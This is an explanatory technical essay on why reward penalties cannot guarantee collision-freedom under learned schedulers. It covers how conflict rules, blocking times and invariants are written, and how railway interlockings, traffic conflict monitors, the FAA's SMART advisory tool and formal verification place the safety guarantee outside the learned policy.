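# Guaranteeing and verifying collision-freedom under learned schedulers

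## What learned schedulers do and why a low collision rate is not enough

A learned scheduler is a program, trained on data or in simulation, that decides which vehicle may use shared infrastructure and when. The infrastructure may be a stretch of railway track, a road intersection, a block of airspace or a warehouse floor. Two vehicles must never hold conflicting space at the same time, and this rule takes priority over punctuality and throughput. Training makes a scheduler perform well on average but does not guarantee that it will always follow the rule. To guarantee that, engineers must add a component that enforces the rule or prove that the trained program follows it.

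*Learning to reschedule platforms* (Zhang, D’Ariano and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example of the problem, in which an arriving train needs a route to its platform while a departing train needs a route out of the station. The two routes share three sections of track. When the signalling system reserves the arriving train's route, it locks every section on that route, then releases each one as the train clears it. The departing train can then get its route only after the arriving train has left the last shared section. A person or a program has to choose which train goes first.

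A train's occupancy of a section is the time for which it holds that section, including margins for approach, braking and clearing. Two occupancies conflict if they overlap in time and are on the same section, or on sections that trains may not use at the same time.

Road traffic, aviation and warehouses have the same structure. *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, 2025) simulates robot vehicles that choose between "go" and "stop" within 30 metres of an intersection without traffic lights. In aviation, the shared space moves with the aircraft. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026) trains a program that tells each aircraft to speed up or slow down in steps of 5 knots, or to hold its speed. It counts a near mid-air collision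 when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other. Warehouse robots move between marked locations on a floor, much as trains move between sections. *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) trains models on movement data from hundreds of thousands of these robots. The models forecast movement and congestion but do not yet control the robots, though Amazon intends to use them as a basis for routing and rescheduling.

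### Why operators want a trained policy

A learned scheduler uses a policy, which is a rule that takes the current state of the system and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. At the junction, the state would include the positions and delays of the trains, and an action would be "clear this route for this train" or "wait". Most of the work described here produces policies by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called a reward after each one. Over many runs, called episodes, it adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

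Learned schedulers are attractive because they make decisions quickly. *Flatland-RL* (Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Swiss Federal Railways run more than 10,000 trains a day over more than 13,000 switches. One late train can disrupt the plan for many others, and the number of possible repairs is enormous. Ten trains can pass a single junction in about 3.6 million different orders, not counting alternative platforms or routes. Timetabling is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only moderately with its size. Dispatching is the same problem under time pressure. *Solving the Train Dispatching problem via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Agasucci, Grani and Lamorgese, 2023) notes that the time for computing an answer is often a few seconds, and that human dispatchers get little or no software support. A learned policy does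 the heavy computation during training, so each later decision takes little computation.

Zhang and colleagues tested their policy on 50 cases with 100 trains each. It took 21 seconds on average to reschedule a large station, against 1,889 seconds for an optimiser that works through the timetable in stages. Its plans were 3.4% worse on average. A simple greedy heuristic was faster still, at 13 seconds, but its plans were 7.9% worse. The argument for learning is therefore that it can produce a good plan in the time available, but this does not hold everywhere. Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* that most dispatching still relies on human expertise and that reinforcement learning often does worse than classical optimisation.

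Some designs use learning for only part of the scheduling. *Learning-Enhanced Reduce-Repair-Refine-Optimize Framework for Real-Time Train Platforming* (Haque, Sehmisch and colleagues, 2026) uses it to predict which routes in the timetable will survive a disruption. The method fixes those routes and passes the smaller problem to an ordinary optimiser, which keeps all the constraints that separate trains. Within 180 seconds, this found a better plan than the full optimiser in 56.7% of cases. A wrong prediction can cause delay, or leave the optimiser with no solution until the method releases some of the fixed routes, but it cannot put two trains on one section at once in the finished plan because the constraints forbid it.

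Zhang and colleagues also handle conflicts outside the policy. Before each decision, an "action mask" removes the routes that are not free, and the policy chooses among the rest. Their reward counts only delays and platform changes. Many other designs have no such mask and rely on the reward to teach the policy to avoid collisions.

### Why a penalty does not exclude collisions

The usual device is a collision penalty. In its simplest form, according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the designer picks a negative number by hand; the policy receives it if a collision occurs and zero otherwise. The penalty then joins the other rewards, for progress or comfort or punctuality, in one sum. Training seeks the policy π with the highest expected total,

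J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where r₁ to r_T are the rewards at each step of an episode and E is the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce.

A policy that rarely causes collisions can have a higher average score than one that never does. Suppose a junction earns 1 point for every train that passes and loses 100 points for a collision. A cautious policy passes 40 trains an hour without collisions and earns 40 points an hour. A bolder one passes 42 trains an hour but causes a collision once every 100 hours on average. Its expected score is 42 − 100 × 0.01 = 41 points an hour, so training to maximize expected score favors it. In general, if the bolder policy earns g more points an hour from passing trains, and each hour has probability p of a collision that loses C points, it scores higher whenever p is smaller than g/C. Raising C lowers this threshold, but no finite C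 brings it to zero.

Published reward functions weigh collisions against other goals. Aziz and Wei set the penalty for a near mid-air collision at 100, while *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), a study of drones, sets it at 1. Neither figure means much without the other terms in its reward, but the gap shows how much the penalty's size is a design choice. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) scores a road intersection by the number of vehicles that get through, minus the number of collisions, minus a penalty for harsh acceleration and jerk, so one extra vehicle getting through cancels one collision.

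Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, tested this systematically. They took nine published reward functions for self-driving and compared two trips: one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total. Knox and colleagues then worked out, for each function, how often a car could crash before driving scored worse than staying parked. Not one of the nine demanded safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. (One of them was written for a racing game, where the standard hardly applies.)

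If the penalty for collisions is very large, a policy that still drives badly may learn that its best option is never to move, as Knox and colleagues discuss. A large penalty may also not help. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff trained a simulated robot arm to work beside a moving person. The arm collided in roughly 20% of episodes, and adding a high penalty for collisions did not improve the training.

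However large the penalty for a collision, a policy learns from it only if a collision happens during training. Agasucci, Grani and Lamorgese (2020), in *Solving the single track train scheduling problem via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained their dispatching policies for 10,000 episodes. If some combination of delays leads to a conflict once in a million episodes, a run of that length has about a 99% chance of never encountering it.

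The risk is greater in situations outside the training conditions, because the expected total doesn't include them. The network still returns an action, but training hasn't directly constrained what it is. Aziz and Wei warn that a policy trained for one airspace structure may fail in another, and that one tuned for moderate traffic may become unsafe in dense traffic. Zhang and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem in their station. In two of the 50 test cases, the policy's plan was more than 20% worse than the optimiser's, which they attributed to unusual patterns of delay. Their action mask was still in place, so the result was extra delay rather than a conflict. If a policy relies only on a penalty, nothing prevents the same kind of misjudgement from causing a conflict.

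Fan's simulations use a reward that favours "go" in proportion to the delay in the lane and penalises collisions. With this penalty, between 0.6% and 3.4% of vehicles still collided in a network of 14 intersections with 7,897 vehicles, depending on the share of robot vehicles and how many intersections they controlled. The baseline was worse, at 2.8% to 6.9%, but even the best learned setting left about 47 vehicles in collisions. The rate was also hard to predict across conditions. Lighter traffic usually lowered it, but in one configuration with 60% robot vehicles, cutting traffic by a quarter raised it from 0.63% to 1.03%.

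### Three different claims about collisions

"The scheduler avoids collisions" can mean that collisions are few on average, that none occurred in the tests, or that none can occur under stated assumptions. Each claim needs different evidence, and the literature does not always distinguish them. For example, *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), a paper on small drones, describes the goal of separation as to "eliminate or minimize" near mid-air collisions. A method that minimises them may not help to eliminate them.

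A low average collision rate measures how often collisions happen under one policy in one mix of traffic. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports failure rates below 0.03% when its system guides three cars through simulated intersections. That is a good result for a learned policy, but at an intersection with 10,000 such encounters a day, a rate of 0.03% would mean three failures daily.

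A policy can pass every test and still have a nonzero failure rate. For example, a policy that fails in 0.03% of encounters will get through 1,000 independent encounters without a failure about three times in four. More runs narrow the range of plausible failure rates, but they still cover only a sample of possible encounters.

Collision-freedom means that the system never reaches a state that contains a conflict, from any permitted starting state and whatever the vehicles and their surroundings do within the stated assumptions. A proof of this property is a guarantee. One counterexample, however improbable, shows that the system is not collision-free.

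A guarantee is different in kind from a very low collision rate. A rate measured in real operation includes the effects of whatever failures occurred, such as failed brakes and faulty position reports. A guarantee that assumes working brakes does not cover brake failure. However, a guarantee has the advantage that its assumptions are written down, so engineers can check each one, whereas the conditions behind a measured average are often unknown even to the people who measured it.

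### Safety, liveness and deadlock

Collision-freedom is what computer scientists call a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs at a definite moment, and a recording up to that moment is enough to prove it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every train reaching its destination. No finite recording can refute that, since the train might still arrive later. In practice operators set a deadline, and a recording can show that a train missed it.

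Collision-freedom is easy to achieve if nothing has to move. A junction with every signal permanently red satisfies it, and so does a fleet of robots with the power off. The same problem arises in reward design, where *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) notes that giving speed too little weight can leave the car standing still.

A less obvious way for a scheduler to be safe but useless is to cause deadlock, a state in which vehicles block one another so that none can ever proceed. For example, two trains facing each other on a single track are deadlocked if neither can reverse, even though they never collide. In Flatland, a railway simulator by Mohanty and colleagues, each grid cell can hold only one train, and the simulator carries out a move only if the next cell will be free. Even a bad policy therefore cannot cause a collision there,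 but it can easily cause deadlock.

Learned dispatchers do cause deadlocks. Castagna and colleagues kept the share of deadlocked trains to 5% or less by training a separate policy to decide when each train may set off. In their hardest test, with 80 trains, about half arrived, and many of the others never left. Penalties prevent deadlocks no more reliably than they prevent collisions. Agasucci and colleagues penalised every deadlock during training in their 2020 experiments, but one of their two policies still deadlocked in 5 of 100 test cases and the other in 10.

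## Writing down which occupancies conflict

Before engineers can guarantee collision-freedom, they have to define a conflict precisely enough for a computer to check. The definition needs a list of resources, a table of the pairs that vehicles may not occupy at the same time, and rules for when an occupancy begins and ends. It must also state what can happen outside the scheduler's control, such as late trains and slippery rails. The guarantee covers only what is written down, so if the table omits two routes that cross, a scheduler can obey every rule and still send two trains into each other.

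### Resources and the conflict table

On most railways, the natural choice of resource is the block section, a stretch of track that only one train may occupy at a time. *DISPLIB* (2025), a library of train dispatching problems, models each block section as one resource and omits the network outside the region the dispatcher controls.

In stations and at junctions, signalling engineers usually work with whole routes from one signal to the next, and list which routes exclude each other. Pachl's *Railway Signalling Principles* (2021) gives a table of these conflicts for a small junction where a single line branches off a double line. Even this layout has 12 routes, and 58 of the 66 possible pairs conflict.

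Many of those pairs would exclude each other even without a table, because they need the same points (the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another) in opposite positions. The table matters most for conflicting routes that the positions of the points don't rule out. Pachl's examples are two routes that lead into the same track from opposite ends, and two routes that meet at a crossing with no movable parts.

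Routes can also conflict even when the trains' intended paths never touch. Many railways reserve an "overlap", a short stretch of track beyond a stop signal, in case a train runs slightly past it. They lock out other routes through that stretch. Some let two trains' overlaps share track, assuming that the two trains won't both overrun at once. This assumption is about the environment, so it belongs in the written rule.

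### Vertex and edge conflicts on a grid

The usual model for warehouse robots is simpler. The floor is a grid of cells, time advances in steps, and at each step a robot either waits or moves to a neighbouring cell. Let πᵢ[t] be the cell of robot i at step t. Veerapaneni, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *Work Smarter Not Harder*, a study of learned policies for large groups of robots, use the two standard definitions of a collision between robots i and j:

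- A vertex conflict occurs when both robots are in the same cell at the same time: πᵢ[t] = πⱼ[t].
- An edge conflict occurs when they swap cells: πᵢ[t] = πⱼ[t+1] and πᵢ[t+1] = πⱼ[t].

The edge condition is necessary because the model records positions only at whole steps. Two robots that swap places in an aisle are in different cells at every step, but they would collide head-on between steps.

Both definitions still allow a robot to enter a cell at the moment another leaves it. A line of robots can then advance together, and if the one in front breaks down, the next one hits it. Nagai and Okumura (2026), in *From Gridworlds to Warehouses*, forbid these "follower collisions". In their model, a robot occupies every cell it sweeps during a step, so one that moves from (0,0) to (2,0) also occupies (1,0), and it keeps (0,0) until the step ends. No two robots may occupy the same cell during the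 same step. This condition rules out vertex, edge and follower collisions, but it requires larger gaps between robots.

### Blocking times and a worked example

A train needs a block for much longer than it is physically there. Railway engineers call this whole period the blocking time. Büker, Graffagnino and colleagues define its limits in *Enhancement of Blocking-time Theory to Represent Future Interlocking Architectures*. It starts when preparing a train's permission to proceed first requires exclusive use of the track. It ends when the train has left completely and the signalling has reset, so that another train can get permission. Time the system spends processing the request beforehand does not count, because other trains can still use the track.

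Pachl divides the blocking time into six parts. Suppose a 200 m train runs at a constant 25 m/s (90 km/h) through a 1,000 m block. The signal that warns the driver about the block stands 1,000 m before the block starts.

| Part of the blocking time | Calculation | Duration | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the route and clearing the signal | assumed | 6 s | 0–6 s |
| Driver's reaction to the warning signal | assumed | 10 s | 6–16 s |
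| Approach from the warning signal to the block | 1,000 ÷ 25 | 40 s | 16–56 s |
| Run through the block | 1,000 ÷ 25 | 40 s | 56–96 s |
| Clearing the block with the whole train | 200 ÷ 25 | 8 s | 96–104 s |
| Releasing the block | assumed | 4 s | 104–108 s |

The train is physically in the block for 48 seconds, but it holds the block for 108.

If an identical train enters the block 60 seconds after the first, its front arrives at 116 s on the same clock, 12 seconds after the first train's rear has left. The two trains are never in the block together. But the second train's blocking time begins at 60 s and the first train's lasts until 108 s, so the two occupancies overlap for 48 seconds, which breaks the rule.

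The rule is strict because the second train needs distance to stop. The second train passes the warning signal at 76 s, when the front of the first train is only halfway through the block. The first train could still break down there, so the signal must warn the second driver to expect a stop. A plan that keeps the second train at full speed depends on the first train clearing the block.

Identical trains in this example must enter the block at least 108 seconds apart. Any additional time between them is buffer time. *Precomputing Multi-Agent Path Replanning Using Temporal Flexibility* (2026), which applies blocking times to the Dutch railway network, uses this buffer time to measure how flexible each train's timing is.

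A train's blocking time can depend on the equipment. In the example, a 100 m overlap beyond the block would add 4 seconds. For cab signalling, which displays permissions on the driver's desk, Pachl uses the train's actual braking distance instead of the fixed distance between signals, which can shorten the approach. Büker and colleagues also add time for transmitting the permission and for errors in the train's own estimate of its position.

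Flatland checks only whether the next cell will be free, so a policy that always passes this check could still break the blocking-time rule on real track.

### The rule as an invariant

An invariant is a statement that is true in every state the system can reach. Once the resources, the table and the occupancies have definitions, the rule is short:

Whenever one vehicle holds resource r while another holds resource s, the pair (r, s) is not in the conflict table.

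The table must also include every pair (r, r), because two vehicles may not hold the same resource. No two vehicles may ever hold a conflicting pair.

This invariant must be paired with a second one, that no vehicle is ever on a resource it does not hold. Without the second, the records could be free of conflicts while a train that had failed to stop in time entered another train's section.

A program can check an invariant one state at a time, in a log, a simulation or a model of the whole system. But a state can satisfy the invariant even when a collision is already unavoidable, so shields use the narrower set of recoverable states.

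For a real junction, engineers break the rule into many specific ones. Busard, Cappart and colleagues (2015) did this in *Verification of railway interlocking systems* for Namêche, a Belgian station with 14 routes. An interlocking controls points and signals and prevents conflicting movements. It depends on data that engineers prepare for each station, and Busard and colleagues wrote 132 invariants to check that data.

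Some of the invariants describe physical outcomes. They require that the fronts of two trains are never in the same place, that no train derails, and that no points move while a train is on them. Others restrict what the interlocking may do. It must never set two incompatible routes together or move locked points, and it may clear a signal only when the track detectors show the whole route to be empty. The physical rules express what people care about, but a simulated collision does not show which line of data caused it. Each interlocking rule concerns a particular route, part of a route or set of points, so the engineer can trace a violation to the fault.

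Even the most obvious rule needs careful wording. Comparing only the fronts of the two trains would miss a case where one train runs into the tail of another that stretches over two sections. The rule about empty track covers that case. Seven further rules needed a different logical form because they describe what must happen next. For example, a signal must return to red immediately after a train starts through its route.

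Busard and colleagues also state their model's assumptions about trains: they obey signals, their speed is not modelled, and they do not stop once they have set off. A proof in this model can expose faulty data, but not a collision caused by poor braking.

### How a written rule goes wrong

Pachl's textbook table contains an example of a missing pair. The row for route 11-B1 correctly excludes 12-A1, but the row for 12-A1 lists "11-A1", a route that does not exist. Routes 11-B1 and 12-A1 need points 1 to 4 in the same position, so the points would not prevent both from being set at once. A program that read only the row of the requested route would grant 12-A1 while 11-B1 was in use. Exclusion must be mutual, so an automatic check that each pair appears in both rows finds this error, but it would not find a pair missing from both.

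Omissions of this kind have reached working railways. RAIB (2010), a review by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes one at Milton Keynes in December 2008, the day after new signalling came into use. A driver waiting at a red signal saw it turn green while another train was still visible ahead. The data for that signal left out the condition that the track must be clear. The designer of one interlocking had changed the data it exchanged with its neighbour, and the neighbour's designer had not fully understood the consequences. A checker and a tester both missed the omission.

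Network Rail's *Stockley Junction* (2014) describes a related failure in west London. In May 2013 a signaller requested a route that conflicted with one already in use. The interlocking correctly refused the new route, but it still moved a set of points that the existing route should have locked. The error had entered the data after the first independent check, and later checks missed it. The standard test specification did not require testers to try every conflicting pair of routes.

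A log checker that uses the faulty table will not find a missing pair, because the table doesn't list that pair as a conflict. The evidence has to come from another source, such as a driver's report or track detectors that show two trains where the layout has room for one. Reviewers therefore need to compare the table with the track plan. Busard and colleagues wrote their rules by hand from the track layout to avoid inheriting errors from the data. When they deliberately removed one lock, their checker produced a head-on collision between two simulated trains.

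Wrong margins are harder to notice because the rule looks complete. *DISPLIB* notes that dispatching models often calculate the release time as the train's length divided by its nominal speed. In the worked example that gives 8 seconds, but a train leaving the block at 5 m/s needs 40. The approach distance can also be too short. A train braking at a constant rate a from speed v needs v²/(2a) to stop. From 25 m/s, that is 625 m at 0.5 m/s², which fits within the 1,000 m approach. At half that rate, on slippery rails, it is 1,250 m, and the train stops 250 m inside the block.

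In October 2024, a passenger train due to wait in a passing loop at Talerddig, in Wales, ran about 1,080 m past its stopping point and hit an oncoming train on the single line beyond. One passenger died. According to RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026), the safety model for the signalling assumed that trains would brake at a predictable rate whatever the grip between wheel and rail, and the design allowed reduced safety margins. Grip on the approach was low, but not exceptionally so for October, and the train's sanding equipment, which should have improved it, delivered no sand. RAIB lists the mismatch between the signalling and train safety models only as a possible underlying factor.

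The train had no permission to enter the single line, so checking permissions alone would not have revealed the overrun. To find margins that are too small, reviewers have to compare the assumed braking distances and clearing times with the worst recorded ones rather than the average. A train detected beyond its stopping point, or still in a section after its calculated release, breaks the companion invariant even if nothing else was nearby.

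Delays can also disrupt a conflict-free plan. *Winning Solution of the Alcrowd SBB Flatland Challenge 2019-2020* (Andreica, 2021) describes how this happens with a planner based on search rather than learning. Trains A and B are moving towards the same cell, and A should arrive first, but A breaks down on the way. B cannot pause in the middle of a move, so it arrives first and breaks the order that the rest of the plan depends on. In Flatland this usually causes deadlock, but where nothing else prevents conflicting occupancies, the same reversal could put the trains in conflict.

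Andreica avoided deadlock in every test case by forbidding two trains from moving towards the same cell during overlapping intervals, but this spaced the trains so far apart that some arrived too late. The winning version relaxed the condition and brought 99% of trains to their destinations on average, though Andreica believes deadlock remains theoretically possible. The error appears in a log as vehicles entering a cell in a different order from the plan. Reviewers can catch it earlier by checking whether the rule refers to planned or actual times, and then simulating a breakdown at the worst moment.

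The last of these errors concerns the "stop" action. Mohanty and colleagues define "halt" as always valid in Flatland, but a slow train takes several steps to reach the next cell and cannot stop on the way, which Andreica's planner had to take into account. Nagai and Okumura make this limit explicit for warehouse robots, which can "stay" only when their speed is zero. A robot moving at three cells per step can slow by only one cell per step at a time, so it travels 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 more cells before it stops. Their planner replaces "stay" with a "stop path" and reserves every cell along it. If a rule reserves only the robot's current cell after a stop command, the log will show the robot in cells it hasn't reserved. Reviewers can find the error without a log by working out which cells the vehicle will cross after the command at each possible speed.

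## Choosing which part of the system carries the guarantee

After writing the rule, engineers have to choose which part of the system will enforce it. A learned scheduler can advise a person, who then decides. It can send requests to an independent protective system that may refuse them. A shield or safety filter can sit between the policy and the vehicles and replace unsafe commands. Or engineers can try to prove that the policy itself never gives an unsafe command, and let it control the vehicles directly.

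| Arrangement | What must be right | Cost in capacity | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to a person | The person's judgement and the procedures for keeping vehicles apart | Traffic cannot exceed what people can handle | Staff accept bad advice unchecked, or it overloads them |
| Requests to a protective system | Its logic, site data, detectors and wiring | Fixed margins, and track locked ahead of each train | A gap in the data lets a conflicting request through |
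| Shield or filter | The model of how vehicles move, and the position reports | Some blocked moves would have turned out safe | A vehicle does something the model rules out |
| Proved policy | The proof, its model, and a match between the proved network and the installed one | The policy may have to be small or cautious for the proof to succeed | Conditions fall outside the proof, with nothing behind the policy |

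Real systems often combine these. A program that advises a railway dispatcher, for example, normally has a protective system behind both of them.

### Advice to a person: the FAA's SMART tool

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched SMART, an advisory tool, over the Washington area on 21 September 2026 and extended it to all 22 centres that manage en route traffic on 10 November. FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the press release announcing the contract, says that SMART coordinates schedules and trajectories before aircraft depart. It analyses airline schedules, weather and airport capacity, predicts where traffic will build up, and recommends routes and departure times.

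The release also says that SMART identifies "potential conflicts", which the FAA's administrator describes as scheduling conflicts that end up as delays. These are not conflicts in the sense used here. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls SMART a "planning layer" and states that controllers "remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated".

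Several people handle a recommendation before it affects a flight. According to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), FAA specialists in Washington study the output and forward recommendations to the agency's national Command Center in Virginia. The Command Center sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them.

The main objection to relying on human decisions is that they protect nobody if the human stops checking the system's recommendations. More than two dozen members of Congress raised this in a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). They cited research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated recommendations, and noted that overwork makes it worse. The United States is short of air traffic controllers. The members also asked whether controllers can override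 a recommendation after their local managers have accepted it.

Phillip Buckendorf, who runs the company that built SMART, has replied that the software only does the computation and the human operators "make the decision" (Ortutay and Funk, 2026, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*). This doesn't answer the objection, because automation bias concerns how people act when they make the final decision themselves.

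The division of work is a better reply. If a manager accepts a poor reroute without checking it, the flight takes a bad path, but a controller still watches it and keeps it clear of other aircraft. The FAA also says that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). A wrong output therefore has to pass through several people before it can move an aircraft.

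However, the two jobs are not fully independent. If the advice sends too many flights into one block of airspace, the controller there has more aircraft to separate and less time for each. Bad planning can therefore make it harder for controllers to keep aircraft apart, even if it never includes an unsafe instruction.

So far, there is little public evidence about this risk. The FAA reports that SMART helped reroute 180 flights between September and 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, but those figures measure efficiency. The letter of 9 October describes a planned 90-day evaluation before any national rollout, but the rollout came after 50 days. The controllers' union told Daleo (2026, *FAA’s Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*) that it had no part in designing, testing or implementing the system. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats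 wrote that they had still received no substantive information showing that the FAA had properly validated the system before expanding it.

### Requests to a railway interlocking

On a railway, the protective system is the interlocking. A dispatcher, human or learned, cannot turn a signal green directly. It can only request a route, and the interlocking then works through a fixed sequence. Busard and colleagues describe it for Namêche, the Belgian station whose rules they wrote out:

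1. **Request.** The dispatcher asks for a route, such as the one from signal CM to track 044.
2. **Check.** The interlocking tests whether another route has already reserved any of the equipment. For this route, it checks that the route is not already set, that six sets of points are free to take the required positions, and that three locks on those points are open. If any test fails, nothing happens.
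3. **Lock.** It reserves the route, closes the locks and commands the points to move. It then compares the positions that the points report with the positions it commanded.
4. **Clear.** It turns the signal green only if the points are in position and the track detectors show the whole route to be empty.
5. **Release.** As the train leaves each part of the route, the interlocking unlocks that part, and other routes can use it.

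At the junction where an arriving and a departing train need the same three sections of track, a badly trained policy might request both routes at once. The interlocking grants one and refuses the other, so the second train waits. The policy might also delay passengers by sending a slow freight train ahead of an express or failing to request a route. It could even cause a deadlock, which an interlocking does not prevent. But as long as the interlocking works and trains obey its signals, no sequence of requests can put two trains on the same section.

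This argument depends on the refusals being correct, and a learned policy may test them harder than a person would. The data error at Stockley Junction stayed hidden until a signaller requested a conflicting route. Experienced signallers rarely request routes they know are unavailable. A policy that requests them hundreds of times a day is more likely to trigger such an error, and would do so in service rather than in a test.

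An interlocking also cannot stop a train that slides past a red signal. The train at Talerddig, for example, slid past its stopping point. Protection against this has to come from braking margins, overlaps and equipment on the train.

Locking track before the train needs it reduces capacity. Releasing the route in parts recovers some of this capacity. Suppose a 200 m train runs at 10 m/s through a route with three 400 m sections. The rear of the train leaves the route after 140 seconds, but it leaves the first section after only 60. If the interlocking releases that section immediately, another train can use it 80 seconds sooner. *Verification of railway interlocking* (Limbrée, Cappart and colleagues, 2016) includes this sequential release in its model of a larger Belgian station because releasing sections early lets more trains through.

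### How engineers verify an interlocking

Most computer-based interlockings in Britain and Belgium use the same basic design, Solid State Interlocking. Every site runs the same core software, with separate site data that holds the rules for each station's routes, points and signals. The errors at Milton Keynes and Stockley were in the site data. Traditionally, engineers check this data by reading it and testing it on a simulator. They can find a missing condition on one signal this way, but errors that appear only under an unusual combination of route requests are much harder to find because there are too many combinations to try.

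A model checker is a program that works through every state a model can reach, so it covers all the combinations. Busard and colleagues' model includes the 14 routes at Namêche, two simulated trains and a simulated controller that issues at most one route request per step. The checker tested all their invariants in under 15 minutes. Checking the seven rules about what must happen next took about 100 hours with the standard method and 10 hours with a faster one the researchers wrote.

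Busard and colleagues also deliberately assigned the wrong lock to a set of points, and the checker found a sequence in which those points moved under a train. The checker can also work out which routes the data allows at the same time. At Namêche, it found 32 sets of three compatible routes and no set of four. Engineers can compare this list with the track plan to find any pair of conflicting routes missing from both rows of the conflict table.

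A proof of this kind covers any dispatcher, however poor its decisions, so it also covers a learned policy, provided that the policy's requests reach the interlocking in the way the model assumes. If the real interface could deliver two requests in the same step, for example, the proof would not cover that case.

This kind of check is hard to scale because each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. Limbrée and colleagues tried it on Braine-l'Alleud, a station with 32 routes and four platforms, and it had not finished after a day. Building the set of reachable states took six days even with only 16 of the routes in use.

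They then split the station into two halves that meet at the platforms. The two halves could send trains towards the same platform from opposite ends, so each half has a contract requiring it to lock a platform against trains from the other side before clearing a signal towards it. The checker verifies each half separately, then verifies that the two contracts together rule out the head-on case. Checking four such contracts took less than 28 seconds, compared with 1,242 seconds on the undivided model. Each half also had nearly 200 rules that concerned it alone, and checking these took another two minutes for one half and seven for the other. When Limbrée and colleagues removed some safety conditions from the data, the tool produced a sequence in which a signal cleared without the lock.

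SafeCap, a British tool, avoids exploring the states altogether. Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs*, explain that it uses induction. For each invariant, the tool proves two things:

- The invariant holds when the interlocking starts up.
- If the invariant holds before a state change, it still holds afterwards, for every change that the site data allows.

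Together these imply that the invariant always holds. A typical interlocking has around 2²⁰⁰⁰ potentially reachable states, far too many to visit, but only about 10,000 possible state changes. Checking each change against some 50 invariants takes about 500,000 short proofs, which a computer can finish quickly. Iliasov and colleagues list three projects, the largest of which had 190 routes and 112,560 state changes. SafeCap checked it against 55 signalling principles, about 6.2 million combinations, in 265 seconds. The smallest, with 64 routes, took 3 seconds.

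Over two years, Iliasov and colleagues used SafeCap on 26 British interlockings. Six were trials on data with known errors, some of them planted, and the tool consistently found them in minutes, where manual checks would have taken weeks. The other 20 were live signalling projects. The reports across all 26 interlockings included clear errors that needed correcting, deliberate exceptions, such as letting one train couple to another, and false alarms.

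SafeCap also found "vulnerabilities", places where the data is safe only because of a condition elsewhere in the layout. For example, an interlocking may check one lock and infer that a second is open because the two always close together. The data is correct until someone edits that condition without knowing that anything depends on it. The omission at Milton Keynes arose in a similar way.

SafeCap proves that the data follows the signalling principles. Expert review and long experience support the principles themselves. Iliasov and colleagues do not claim to prove that trains cannot collide, which they call "almost hopeless" in the strictest sense, because drivers misjudge braking and some operations, such as sharing a platform, rely on human procedures. The proof also holds only if installers placed the equipment as the plans show and wired it to match the data. As of 2022, SafeCap only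 supplemented manual checking and testing, and its developers were preparing the safety case needed before it could replace any of that work.

### The conflict monitor in a traffic-signal cabinet

Road junctions with traffic lights use a much simpler protective device. In North America, the roadside cabinet that holds the signal controller also holds a separate unit called a conflict monitor or, in newer cabinets, a malfunction management unit. It measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps. If two conflicting directions both receive a green, yellow or walk signal for about half a second, the monitor disconnects the controller and switches the junction to flashing lights. A flashing red light means the same as a stop sign. The junction normally stays in this state until a technician finds the fault and resets the monitor.

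The monitor gets its conflict table from a small circuit card on which a technician marks the pairs of movements that may run together. It treats every unmarked pair as a conflict. This is safer than listing the conflicts, because if the technician forgets to mark a permitted pair, the junction flashes unnecessarily and someone comes to look, whereas a conflict missing from a list would have no visible effect until two vehicles met.

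A learned policy can choose which direction gets the next green without any change to the monitor, because the monitor's check doesn't depend on how the controller reached its decision. But the monitor provides narrower protection than an interlocking. An interlocking checks a route before the signal clears, whereas the monitor reacts after a conflict has appeared. The monitor also has no information about vehicles, so it cannot detect whether a lorry is still crossing when the other direction turns green. The yellow and all-red periods therefore have to be long enough for vehicles to clear, and engineers should prevent the policy from shortening them.

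### Why integrity levels favour a small protective layer

Safety engineers assign each function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, according to how far it must be trusted. Each level is ten times stricter than the one below. For level 4, the European rail standard EN 50129 sets a dangerous failure rate between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour for each function. At the upper limit, one function would fail dangerously about once in 11,400 years of continuous operation. A large network needs such a low rate because it runs many of these functions at once. If 10,000 of them failed at that rate, there would be a dangerous failure somewhere on the network about every 14 months.

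Learned policies are far from meeting level 4. At the busy intersection, a 0.03% failure rate means three failures a day, or one every eight hours. If all of them were dangerous, the rate would be more than 12 million times the upper limit for level 4. Even if a policy were good enough, showing it by testing alone would take far more hours than anyone could run.

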